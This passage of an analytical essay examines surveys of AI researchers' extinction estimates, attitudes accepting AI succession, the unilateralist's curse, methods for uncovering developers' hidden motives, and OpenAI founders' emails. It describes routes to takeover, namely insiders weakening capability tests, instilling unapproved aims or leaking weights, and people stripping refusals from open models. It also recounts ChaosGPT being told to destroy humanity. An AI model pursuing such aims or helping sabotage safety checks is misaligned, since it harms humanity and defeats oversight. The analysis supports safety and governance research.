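| 2022 | About 4,300 authors from two conferences | 738 (17%) | 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment |
| 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment |
| 2024 | 19,874 authors from the same six | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 qualified | 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment |

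In 2016 Grace asked respondents how likely five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Andrew Critch and Krueger quote the medians in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020): 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

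Since 2022 she has also asked directly for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, lists two variants that some respondents received at random instead. One covers only the next 100 years, and the other only catastrophes that happen because people can't control advanced AI.

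AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about them, gives a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The doubling of the median in little more than a year exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The response rate also fell, so a slightly different mix of people may have replied.

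Grace also asked respondents what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, including only 9% who chose a much slower one, up from 5% the year before. The researchers don't agree on slowing down, although half of them see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

Those answers predate the resignations and public warnings of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews in which nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. The poll covered only 103 people, too few to show whether opinion has changed.

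### Whether the surveys exaggerate the fear

Some researchers think Grace's questions push people towards alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them are written from a doomer's perspective, and that some require respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen.

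Wording affects the answers. In 2022 and 2023 the median was 5% on the general question but 10% on the version about losing control of AI. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The 2024 respondents gave a median date of 2042 for when machines could outperform people at every task, but 2098 for when they could take over every occupation.

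A forecasting study that Grace discusses in AI Impacts' *FAQ* provides a more extreme example. One group gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds of "1 in X" and first showed examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. She also doubts that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would write 5% when they could write 0% or 1%.

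People also name different worries when a question doesn't mention extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on an open question that nearly 4,000 researchers answered. Most of them wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys are consistent, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

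Grace's critics have also questioned her funding, some of which came from organisations linked to effective altruism. She answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents, who receive about $50 each.

Low response rates are a more serious problem. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), one reader suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The audience at a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI shows how large such an effect can be. They answered a question adapted from Grace's before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as about 50%, ten times the median among Grace's researchers in 2023. They had chosen to attend an event about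 the danger, but they also weren't AI researchers and answered more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

Grace took several precautions against this. Her 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few left in protest when they reached the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety campaigners can't have produced the 2023 result by themselves.

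About 760 published researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, even assuming that nobody who ignored the 2024 invitation shares the concern. The fear therefore extends well beyond a few campaigners.

A developer's sincere estimate of the chance of extinction is evidence of what that developer believes, and whether somebody is reckless depends on that belief. The estimate doesn't show that the fear is justified, because nobody can test a 10% chance of extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious ones.

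### Expecting a catastrophe and wanting one

A high p(doom) doesn't show that someone wants a catastrophe. A campaigner who hopes to ban superintelligence and a successionist who hopes it takes over could both put theirs at 60%.

Grace's wording makes the answers even harder to interpret, because it combines extinction with disempowerment, which some people might welcome. A commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong post, suggested that some puzzling results would make sense if certain respondents thought severe disempowerment was good. The commenter had misread which questions to compare and partly withdrew the idea. Even so, if people permanently handed power to virtuous AIs, as in the scenario Scott Alexander favours, one respondent might count that as a catastrophe and another as a success.

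People who publicly give the highest figures usually mean them as warnings. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

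*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates by current and former company researchers. Geoffrey Irving puts the risk at roughly 50% but gives no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition makes his estimate an argument for regulation or a slowdown, and it would be a mistake to average it with the others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's figure of 25%, which is the chance that things go "really, really badly" and could include disasters that most people survive.

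Many worried researchers are also optimists. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. They may think the gamble is worth taking, a view Bostrom's calculations would support if only living people count. They may be wrong, but they expect people to benefit.

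Researchers who see little danger don't necessarily know more about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, the people least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. Some of them may have dismissed the danger without knowing the arguments, but others may have read a little, found the arguments weak and seen no reason to continue.

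Opinion inside the leading companies is harder to measure. Grace's team thinks the companies' staff are probably under-represented in the latest survey, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than the company researchers. Company staff may therefore be more likely than the survey's respondents to expect something like a singularity, though 25 interviews are too few to show how much more likely.

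Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former AI company employees, whom it found through its own contacts. Smartmania reports that safety teams are over-represented and that mainly people with something to say agreed to talk. The interviews show that some insiders are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

### How many would accept extinction

None of these surveys asked researchers whether they would accept or welcome replacement by AI, and no published survey seems to have asked company staff directly.

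The most specific figures are Critch's personal estimates, which AI Frontiers quotes. He thinks about 5% of AI professionals believe humanity should embrace going extinct, as most species do, because AI will be fitter for survival. He thinks about another 10% are comfortable with extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior and the universe would be better if it replaced us entirely. If the two groups don't overlap, they total about 15%.

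Critch has worked in the field for years, so his impression is some evidence. But AI Frontiers doesn't cite a survey to support it or say whom he counts as an AI professional. His estimate could easily be too high, because people are more likely to remember a colleague who calmly accepted human extinction than colleagues who never mentioned it. It could also be too low if people with this opinion keep it to themselves.

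The AI Frontiers essay uses the 10% figure to argue that utilitarian reasoning is more common than accelerationism among the industry's leaders, but the figure doesn't support that conclusion. Someone might think AI will be morally superior because it won't be cruel or dishonest, without believing that only the sum of wellbeing matters. In addition, Critch's estimates are for AI professionals in general, not executives.

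Gladstone AI, a consultancy, was vaguer in a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, referring to a "small but important contingent" of people with such views. Gladstone consulted more than 200 people in government, universities and AI companies, so the remark may be based on real conversations. But the phrase could describe 1% of the industry or 10%, and the report's wider purpose was to argue for much stricter controls on AI.

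In at least one named case, Michael Druggan, who worked at Musk's AI company xAI, expressed opinions on X that AI Frontiers describes as accelerationist. Shortly afterwards he announced that he no longer worked there, because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". AI Frontiers infers that companies may dismiss people who express such views openly, and that others therefore keep quiet.

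That is plausible, but the case also suggests that xAI didn't want an employee publicly associated with those opinions, which is some evidence against the claim that such companies exist to act on them. The company may have disagreed with Druggan, or it may only have disliked the publicity. Either way, his departure involved one employee and one employer, and it doesn't show how many silent colleagues agreed with him.

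Accepting extinction is also very different from trying to cause it. If a company has 2,000 technical staff and Critch's figures are right, about 300 of them would be comfortable with extinction. If one in a hundred of those would break the company's rules to bring about a machine takeover, that would be three people. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and the true number could be zero. A survey of attitudes alone can't settle how dangerous these beliefs are, because the danger depends on how many people would act on them and who those people are.

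### The unilateralist's curse

Under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic of several developers can endanger everyone, even when all of them mean well and their average estimate is sound. The idea comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), a paper by Bostrom and fellow Oxford philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg.

For example, suppose releasing an AI system would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates the value with a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly conclude that the release is beneficial about 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%. To bring that chance back down to 16%, each of the five would have to hold off unless their estimate was above about +0.8.

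No one in this example wants to cause harm or ignores a risk they believe in. The curse arises from honest error, so the proposed remedies suit honest people, such as comparing estimates before acting or deferring to the group's judgment. These would help a developer who had misjudged the risk, but they wouldn't restrain a successionist who understood the risk and disagreed that the outcome was bad.

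The arithmetic is similar in both cases, however. If each of n capable actors independently has a probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 23% for five actors and 40% for ten. This 5% is illustrative and unrelated to Critch's 5%, which is a guess about attitudes. If the same ten actors faced the choice afresh every year with the same odds, the chance that at least one would go ahead within five years would be 92%.

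The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, but leading AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and often share investors. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, all ten would go ahead or none would, and the chance that any of them did would stay at 5%. Rivalry links their decisions in another way, because one company going ahead makes the others more likely to follow.

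The formula also assumes that each actor can go ahead alone. Requiring a second person's approval is an effective safeguard against a rogue individual. If two people in each of the ten companies must agree to a dangerous step, and each independently has a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that a given company goes ahead falls from 5% to 0.25%. The chance that any of the ten goes ahead falls from 40% to about 2.5%.

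But a second signature protects much less if the first signatory chooses the second. A founder who hires people because they share his vision could end up with two signatories who always agree, and the chance for his company would return to 5%. Shared beliefs therefore make it more likely that nobody inside a company objects, even though they make it less likely that one of many companies acts differently from the rest.

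### Who could act alone

A lone engineer can't train a frontier model. That takes a data centre, a very large budget and many specialists, most of whom would notice if somebody used the company's computers for a private project. The number of successionists a company employs is therefore a poor guide to the number of capable actors in the formula.

Some other harmful acts would be easier than training a model, though. An employee with the right access might copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and pass them to someone else. A senior researcher could do more without stealing anything. Someone who designs the tests for dangerous abilities could make them too easy, and someone who helps to shape a model's character could try to give it aims that his employer never approved. Colleagues would review this work, so the harm he could do depends heavily on how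 carefully they check it.

An executive could act on such views without hiding his actions, because he can set the budget, choose a release date and overrule a worried safety team as part of his job. He can also cite ordinary reasons, such as revenue or a rival's progress, for a decision he favours on other grounds. The staff who carry it out needn't share his hopes or even know about them. A founder who wants humanity replaced could therefore pursue that aim through a company of 5,000 employees, none of whom share it.

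Normally a board can remove such an executive, but some founders control the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. The second-hand stories about Page's enthusiasm for digital life matter more because he has this voting power. But Page gave up his executive post in 2019, and even with Brin's support he would need directors, managers and researchers to carry out any plan.

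Formal control can also differ from real control. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The staff's support protected Altman even though he had no controlling shareholding. Staff could in principle use the same threat to stop a chief executive who announced something they found abhorrent, but they are much less likely to stop one who asks them to accept a little more risk than last year.

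If Critch's 15% applied to company heads, and five of them were random draws from the profession, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was comfortable with human extinction. But they aren't random draws. Founders had to take AGI seriously before most people did, which may make such opinions more common among them, but they also have more to lose and face far more public scrutiny than most people. The calculation shows only that a minority opinion could plausibly reach the top of one company, not what any particular founder believes.

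Outsiders are the most numerous group and the hardest to supervise. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models and train them to stop refusing harmful tasks. Nobody can recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use such a model for mass killing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would try.

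In April 2023 an anonymous user named an autonomous agent ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's closed GPT-4 model, searched for information about nuclear weapons and posted menacing messages on Twitter. This was probably a stunt, and trying to destroy humanity is very different from succeeding, but it shows that somebody will give the instruction once a system can accept it.

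Biology would be a more serious route. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI might trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an attempt would more likely fail than work, because making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps. Outsiders are also limited for now because they mostly work with weaker models than the companies have, but this protection shrinks as open models improve.

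The balance between these groups may change as AI takes over more of its own development. In the interviews with 25 leading researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. They most often raised concerns about concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also lists the centralisation of power among the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years.

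An AI Frontiers essay argues that once automation makes AI development less dependent on particular people's talents, the US government could block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies without losing their work. But the same change could help a controlling founder, who would no longer need hundreds of reluctant engineers to build what he wants. Their threat to resign, which was decisive at OpenAI in 2023, would be much less effective. The second signature would then have to come from an auditor or regulator whom the founder couldn't appoint or dismiss.

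## Evidence that could tell the motives apart

An auditor with the power to block a founder's plans would want to know why the founder had made them. The founder's stated reasons might not help, because he could cite a rival's progress whatever his real motive was. The auditor needs evidence that would be more likely under one motive than another.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose an executive is either a believer, who works on AI because he expects superintelligence to transform the world, or a salesman, who only wants to raise money. At first we think the two equally likely. Then he publicly promises that his company will build superintelligence. If 90% of believers and 70% of salesmen would make that promise (all percentages here are illustrative), then among 100 believers and 100 salesmen, 160 people would make it, and 90 of them would be believers. The promise therefore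 raises the chance that he is a believer only from 50% to about 56%.

Suppose we find a private note instead, in which he tells a friend he would build superintelligence even if it never made any money. If 50% of believers would write such a note but only 10% of salesmen, the chance that he is a believer rises to 50 in 60, or about 83%. Fewer believers would write the note than make the promise, but the note is much better evidence because so few salesmen would write it.

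Philosophers call the general rule the law of likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The promise has a ratio of about 1.3 and the note a ratio of 5. A much rarer note, written by 5% of believers and 1% of salesmen, would be equally strong evidence.

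The strength of the conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If only one executive in ten is a believer, the promise raises the chance that a given executive is one from 10% to 12.5%, and the note raises it to about 36%. Accusing a founder of an unusual motive, such as wanting humanity replaced, therefore requires stronger evidence than accusing him of wanting money.

Repeating a public promise adds almost no evidence about an executive's motive, because an executive who makes the promise once will probably keep making it whatever his motive. Ten promises would raise a 50% probability to about 92% if each were independent of the others, so treating repeated promises as independent overstates the evidence.

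Finding no evidence of belief is itself some evidence against it. If we read everything the executive ever wrote and found no such note, the chance that he is a believer would fall from 50% to 36%. If our search would have turned up only one such note in ten, it would fall only to 49%. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book of advice first written for CIA analysts, warns against ruling out deception just because there is no sign of it, since a good deceiver leaves little trace. A critic can therefore keep suspecting that a founder secretly wants succession, but a search that finds nothing can't strengthen the suspicion.

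### What each motive predicts

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes each row in turn and asks how well that evidence fits every explanation. Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. A company's decision to keep building AI after warning about it is similarly weak evidence of its motive, because several very different motives could lead to that decision.

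The table below gives predictions for five motives. Each prediction is a deduction about a developer with only that motive, but real developers may have several.

| Test | Wish for succession | Hope of utopia | Profit | Fear of rivals | Honest disbelief in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shows that a system is dangerous | Carries on if the AI would make a good heir | Pauses if waiting improves the odds, unless a rival would go first | Pauses if the danger threatens sales or could bring lawsuits | Carries on unless the rival pauses | Doubts the result, but pauses if it holds up |
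| Profit disappears | Looks for other money | Looks for other money | Stops | Looks for other money while the rival continues | No clear prediction |
| Rivals offer to stop | Refuses or stalls | Accepts a pause but refuses a permanent ban | Accepts if stopping pays | Accepts if he can check that they have stopped | Sees no need |
| Private words differ from public ones | Welcomes replacement only in private | Hopes for utopia in both | Talks about utopia in public and revenue in private | Worries about rivals in both | Dismisses the danger in both |
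| He spoke before any reward was in view | Already argued for machine heirs | Already hoped for superintelligence | Showed no interest in AGI | Showed no interest until a rival began | Already thought the risk small |
| A safeguard protects people but weakens the system | Opposes it if it keeps AI under human control for good | Accepts it unless a rival would then win | Accepts it if customers or regulators insist | Accepts it if rivals must too | Thinks it a waste |

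The clearest test of whether a developer wants only money is whether he stops when the work becomes unprofitable, but this test is rarely possible while investors expect large returns later. If he says he races only because others do, a good test is to offer him a chance to stop along with his rivals. He should accept if he can verify that they have stopped, though an honest developer could also refuse because he doubts he can verify it.

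Opposition to certain safeguards can help to identify successionists. A successionist may have no objection to a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon, but he has much more reason to oppose a rule that people must always be able to shut down or retrain any AI. The test works best when the safeguard costs almost nothing, because profit and rivalry could also explain why a company would reject an expensive one.

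A developer's response to danger is easier to interpret if the developer said beforehand what would count as danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a company says which protections it will need if a model gains a particular ability. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by then. Without such a commitment, a developer who carries on after a worrying test can say that the result wasn't serious enough to stop. But these commitments can be voluntary, and a company that writes its own conditions can change them.

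None of the six tests separates hope of utopia from fear of rivals very well during a race, because anyone who hopes for utopia also fears that a careless rival will ruin it. Either motive would lead a developer to continue after a danger appeared, seek new funding if profits disappeared and accept a joint pause. A permanent ban should distinguish the two motives, because only the utopian would lose something he wants. But the utopian could justify refusing by saying that nobody could enforce a ban forever, and a developer who only feared rivals might sincerely give the same reason. Early statements don't distinguish the motives either, since singularitarian writing has treated rivalry as a driving force since 1993.

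A profit motive and honest disbelief are also hard to tell apart in someone whose salary has shaped his opinions, because he will play down the risk in private as well as in public. A patient successionist and a cautious utopian may behave alike for years, because they disagree only about who should be in control once an AI has proved trustworthy.

It would be a mistake to choose a motive by counting the boxes that fit it. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of Heuer's method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of them trained in it. They had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to from 12 pieces of evidence and the size of each tribe. Only three of the 25 trained analysts took the sizes into account, compared with 13 of the other 25. Nine of the trained analysts and eight of the others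 chose the most likely tribe. A table like this can help someone notice weak evidence, but it can also distract them from asking how common a motive was in the first place.

### How the evidence can mislead

Public statements are often cheap talk, meaning that the speaker can make them easily whether or not they are true. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's stated commitment to behave ethically signals ethical intent only if the people who make such commitments reliably keep them. Rosenstock also warns against treating every misleading signal as proof of bad intentions, since the sender may not have intended to communicate anything.

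Developers can make a promise more believable by risking their reputation or spending money on it. CSET lists four ways to do this. A company can make a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break, spend money at the start on facilities for testing models, or accept inspections that will keep costing it money. It can also spend money that it may recover, for instance by investing in models whose workings people can understand. Such models might also sell better, so a company that cared only about profit could make the same investment.

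A very ambitious developer could be willing to make any of these sacrifices. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make this point about states. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them, and conclude that an aggressive government might give up a great deal while it waited for an overwhelming advantage. The same reasoning applies to a founder who values the singularity at a trillion dollars. If cancelling a product costs him a billion dollars but wins enough public trust to raise his chance of success by one percentage point, that increase is worth ten billion dollars to him, so he would cancel the product whatever he planned to do afterwards.

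Patell and Guest also point out that people leave office and that those who stay can change their aims, particularly as they get close to great power. A founder's honest promise may therefore be a poor guide to what the company will do ten years later. The absence of a promise that requires sacrifice can also mislead. Rosenstock notes that signals requiring sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success, so a well-meaning company might be unable to send one.

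People may adjust even their private remarks to suit the listener. A founder who emails a wealthy believer may exaggerate his hopes for the singularity, and one who writes to his finance director may leave them out. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, say that people misreport a sensitive view when they have in mind someone who might judge them, believe that this person could work out their answer, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An AI company employee who would accept human extinction might hide that view for fear of his employer. At a party full of successionists, he might claim to be more comfortable with extinction than he is.

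People also judge themselves, so someone who wants to think he is saving humanity may describe his motives wrongly even in a diary that nobody else will read. The diary is evidence of what he sincerely believes about himself, but his choices may be better evidence of what he wants.

Mixed motives cause a more basic problem, because the law of likelihood compares hypotheses that can't both be true, and a man can be both a believer and a salesman. It makes more sense to ask whether losing either motive would change his decision, but that test can fail too. If he wants both money and utopia, and either would be enough to keep him working, he will carry on after losing one of them. His decision then wouldn't show how much the lost motive had mattered.

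Court cases produce private documents, but the lawyers on each side choose the ones that help them. Suppose an innocent executive has written 10,000 messages, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of sounding sinister out of context. We should expect about ten to sound sinister, and at least one almost certainly will. The private note in the earlier example was strong evidence because only 10% of salesmen would write it. But if a lawyer has searched a whole archive for such a note, nearly every salesman's archive might contain one, and the ratio could fall from 5 to close to 1. It would help to read the messages before and after the note, and to know how many others the lawyer rejected.

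### Asking people about views they hide

Surveys can protect people who hold unpopular opinions by hiding which respondents hold them. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group receives a list of ordinary statements, such as "I worked last weekend" or "I have a degree in physics". The other receives the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity". Everyone says only how many statements they agree with.

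If the group with the longer list agrees with 2.18 statements on average and the other group with 2.10, the difference is 0.08. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so about 8% of respondents hold the hidden view. Nobody can identify them, except those who agree with every statement on the longer list.

*Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the technique to language models, explains that this calculation assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others and that people report their totals truthfully. An engineer who is shocked by the sensitive statement, or suspects a trap, might violate either assumption.

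The method's main drawback is that it is very imprecise. On Blair and colleagues' figures, an 8% result from a survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 16%. With 500 people the margin would be about 16 points, too wide to be useful for a single company. Researchers can halve the variance by giving everyone two different lists and adding the sensitive statement to one of them, which would cut the margin for 2,000 people to about five and a half points.

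A direct anonymous question may therefore come closer to the truth even if some people lie. According to the corrected figures in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is better only if lying would distort the direct answer by more than 5.6 percentage points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. If 8% of staff would accept replacement but only 3% admitted it, the distortion would be five points, so a direct question would be better in the smaller survey and a list experiment in the larger one.

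Blair and colleagues compared direct answers with list experiments on many subjects and found that the distortion was usually below ten points. On questions where researchers expected people to hide something, the corrected average distortion was 3.5 points, but citizens of authoritarian countries overstated their support for their governments by about 14 points. Nobody knows whether AI company staff would answer more like those citizens or more like ordinary survey respondents. No published survey seems to have asked them even directly, so a direct question would be an inexpensive first step.

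Records can reveal behavior that both direct questions and list experiments miss. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 2,500 people who answer online studies for money whether they had ever used AI to help with one. Asked directly, 11% said yes. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14%, with a range of about 10% to 19%, so it provided no clear evidence that people had lied. Sehgal and colleagues then examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers who had agreed to share them, and found that 68% had used AI to help with a study at least once.

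Those 408 people are unusual in that they all used ChatGPT at least weekly, but so did about 63% of the people in the survey. If that 63% behaved like the 408, the true figure for the survey would be at least 43%, even if none of the other respondents had ever used AI in this way. Forgetting may explain some of the gap, because AI helped with only 1% of the studies in the records. A list experiment gives people a reason to be honest, but it can't make them remember what they did or recognise a motive they have hidden from themselves.

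### Interviews, records and comparisons between companies

A list experiment also can't show what a particular founder wants, or whether anyone has acted on a view. Interviews can show both if people feel safe enough to answer. An independent body could promise staff legal protection, keep their names from the company and delay publication until nobody could easily identify them. It should invite everyone in a particular job rather than rely on volunteers. Blair and colleagues cite experiments in which the interviewer's race, gender or apparent religiosity affected the answers. An interviewer known for campaigning against AI may have a similar effect, so the body could have sceptics conduct half the interviews and compare the results.

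Auditors could check these accounts against records of decisions. They should choose the decisions at random, so that neither the company nor its critics can select them, and read what the executives knew at the time and which options they rejected. They could then compare similar decisions made under different conditions. If a company delayed risky releases when it had a long lead but not when a rival was close, that would be evidence that it feared rivals, though profit might also explain it. If it rejected cheap safeguards even when it had a long lead and nothing to gain from rejecting them, the auditors would have more reason to suspect a wish for succession. Records from before the audit are especially valuable, because executives who know that auditors will read their records may write them with that in mind.

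Comparing companies could show whether founders' beliefs matter at all. If singularitarian founders make companies more reckless, their companies should take greater risks than others that face the same investors, rivals and laws. But there are very few companies to compare. Suppose three have such founders and three don't, and researchers rank all six by recklessness. Even if beliefs made no difference, there would be a one-in-20 chance that the three believers' companies ranked as the three most reckless. Even a perfect result would be only moderately strong evidence, and copying between companies would make any difference harder to find. Researchers could also compare a company before and after a change of chief executive, when its leader's beliefs change but much of its staff and many of its rivals stay the same. But boards often replace a chief executive because they want a different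 strategy, so a change in behaviour afterwards may have begun with the board.

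## What the companies' conduct and internal records show

Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI has given outsiders an unusually close view of the founders' private discussions. The evidence included their emails and the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The records that bear most on motive date from 2015 to 2018, before OpenAI had much to sell. For later years the evidence is mostly the companies' conduct, especially in the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests and their makers had to decide whether to carry on.

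### The founders' emails

According to *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of court exhibits on LessWrong, Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up programme he then ran. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

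That email already combines belief in general AI, fear of a rival and an interest in money. Rivalry therefore explains OpenAI's founding better than it explains DeepMind's. OpenAI's founders feared Google from the start, though Yudkowsky and Soares are right that fear of China came later. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

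Altman was writing to a rich man who already feared AI, so he may have chosen his arguments to suit his reader. His more detailed proposals are harder to explain as flattery. In June 2015 he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that the researchers' financial rewards shouldn't depend on what they built, which would remove some of the conflict of interest. In November he suggested bylaws that would prevent anyone from releasing a technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. Someone who wanted that danger would have had little reason to volunteer such a rule, though proposing it required no sacrifice before there was any technology to release. Altman also expected to consult few people. In the June email he wrote that a board of five would decide when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates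 and two other wealthy technologists.

The founders' private reasons sometimes differed from their public ones. In December 2015 Altman drafted a launch statement about spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible". A few weeks later an acquaintance warned Musk that publishing everything could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup". Critics can fairly call this misleading, but Sutskever's private reason for becoming less open was caution, and by March 2016 Brockman was drafting a reply to Wired magazine admitting that OpenAI might one day hold back a dangerous technology.

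Early OpenAI employees did not maximise their salaries. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers $175,000 a year and a bonus of about $125,000, while Brockman noted that one researcher had a verbal offer of roughly $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory. People who accept that much less probably want something besides pay, perhaps a good future, interesting work or a safer outcome than Google would produce, but the salaries don't show which.

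None of the emails from these first sixteen months expresses a wish for machines to replace people. Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to use such a statement if they had found one, since they accused OpenAI of abandoning a mission to benefit humanity. Its absence is therefore some evidence against a hidden wish for succession, but not strong evidence, because few people would put that wish in an email to Musk.

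### Brockman's notes

The most quoted line in the case comes from a journal entry that Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017, when Brockman was considering whether OpenAI could escape from Musk, who wanted to run it. Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the line in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* reports that OpenAI confirmed the journal was real but did not address that passage in its public reply.

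ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) reports that Brockman agreed under questioning that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and said "it definitely mattered". On 4 May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to the company's non-profit foundation.

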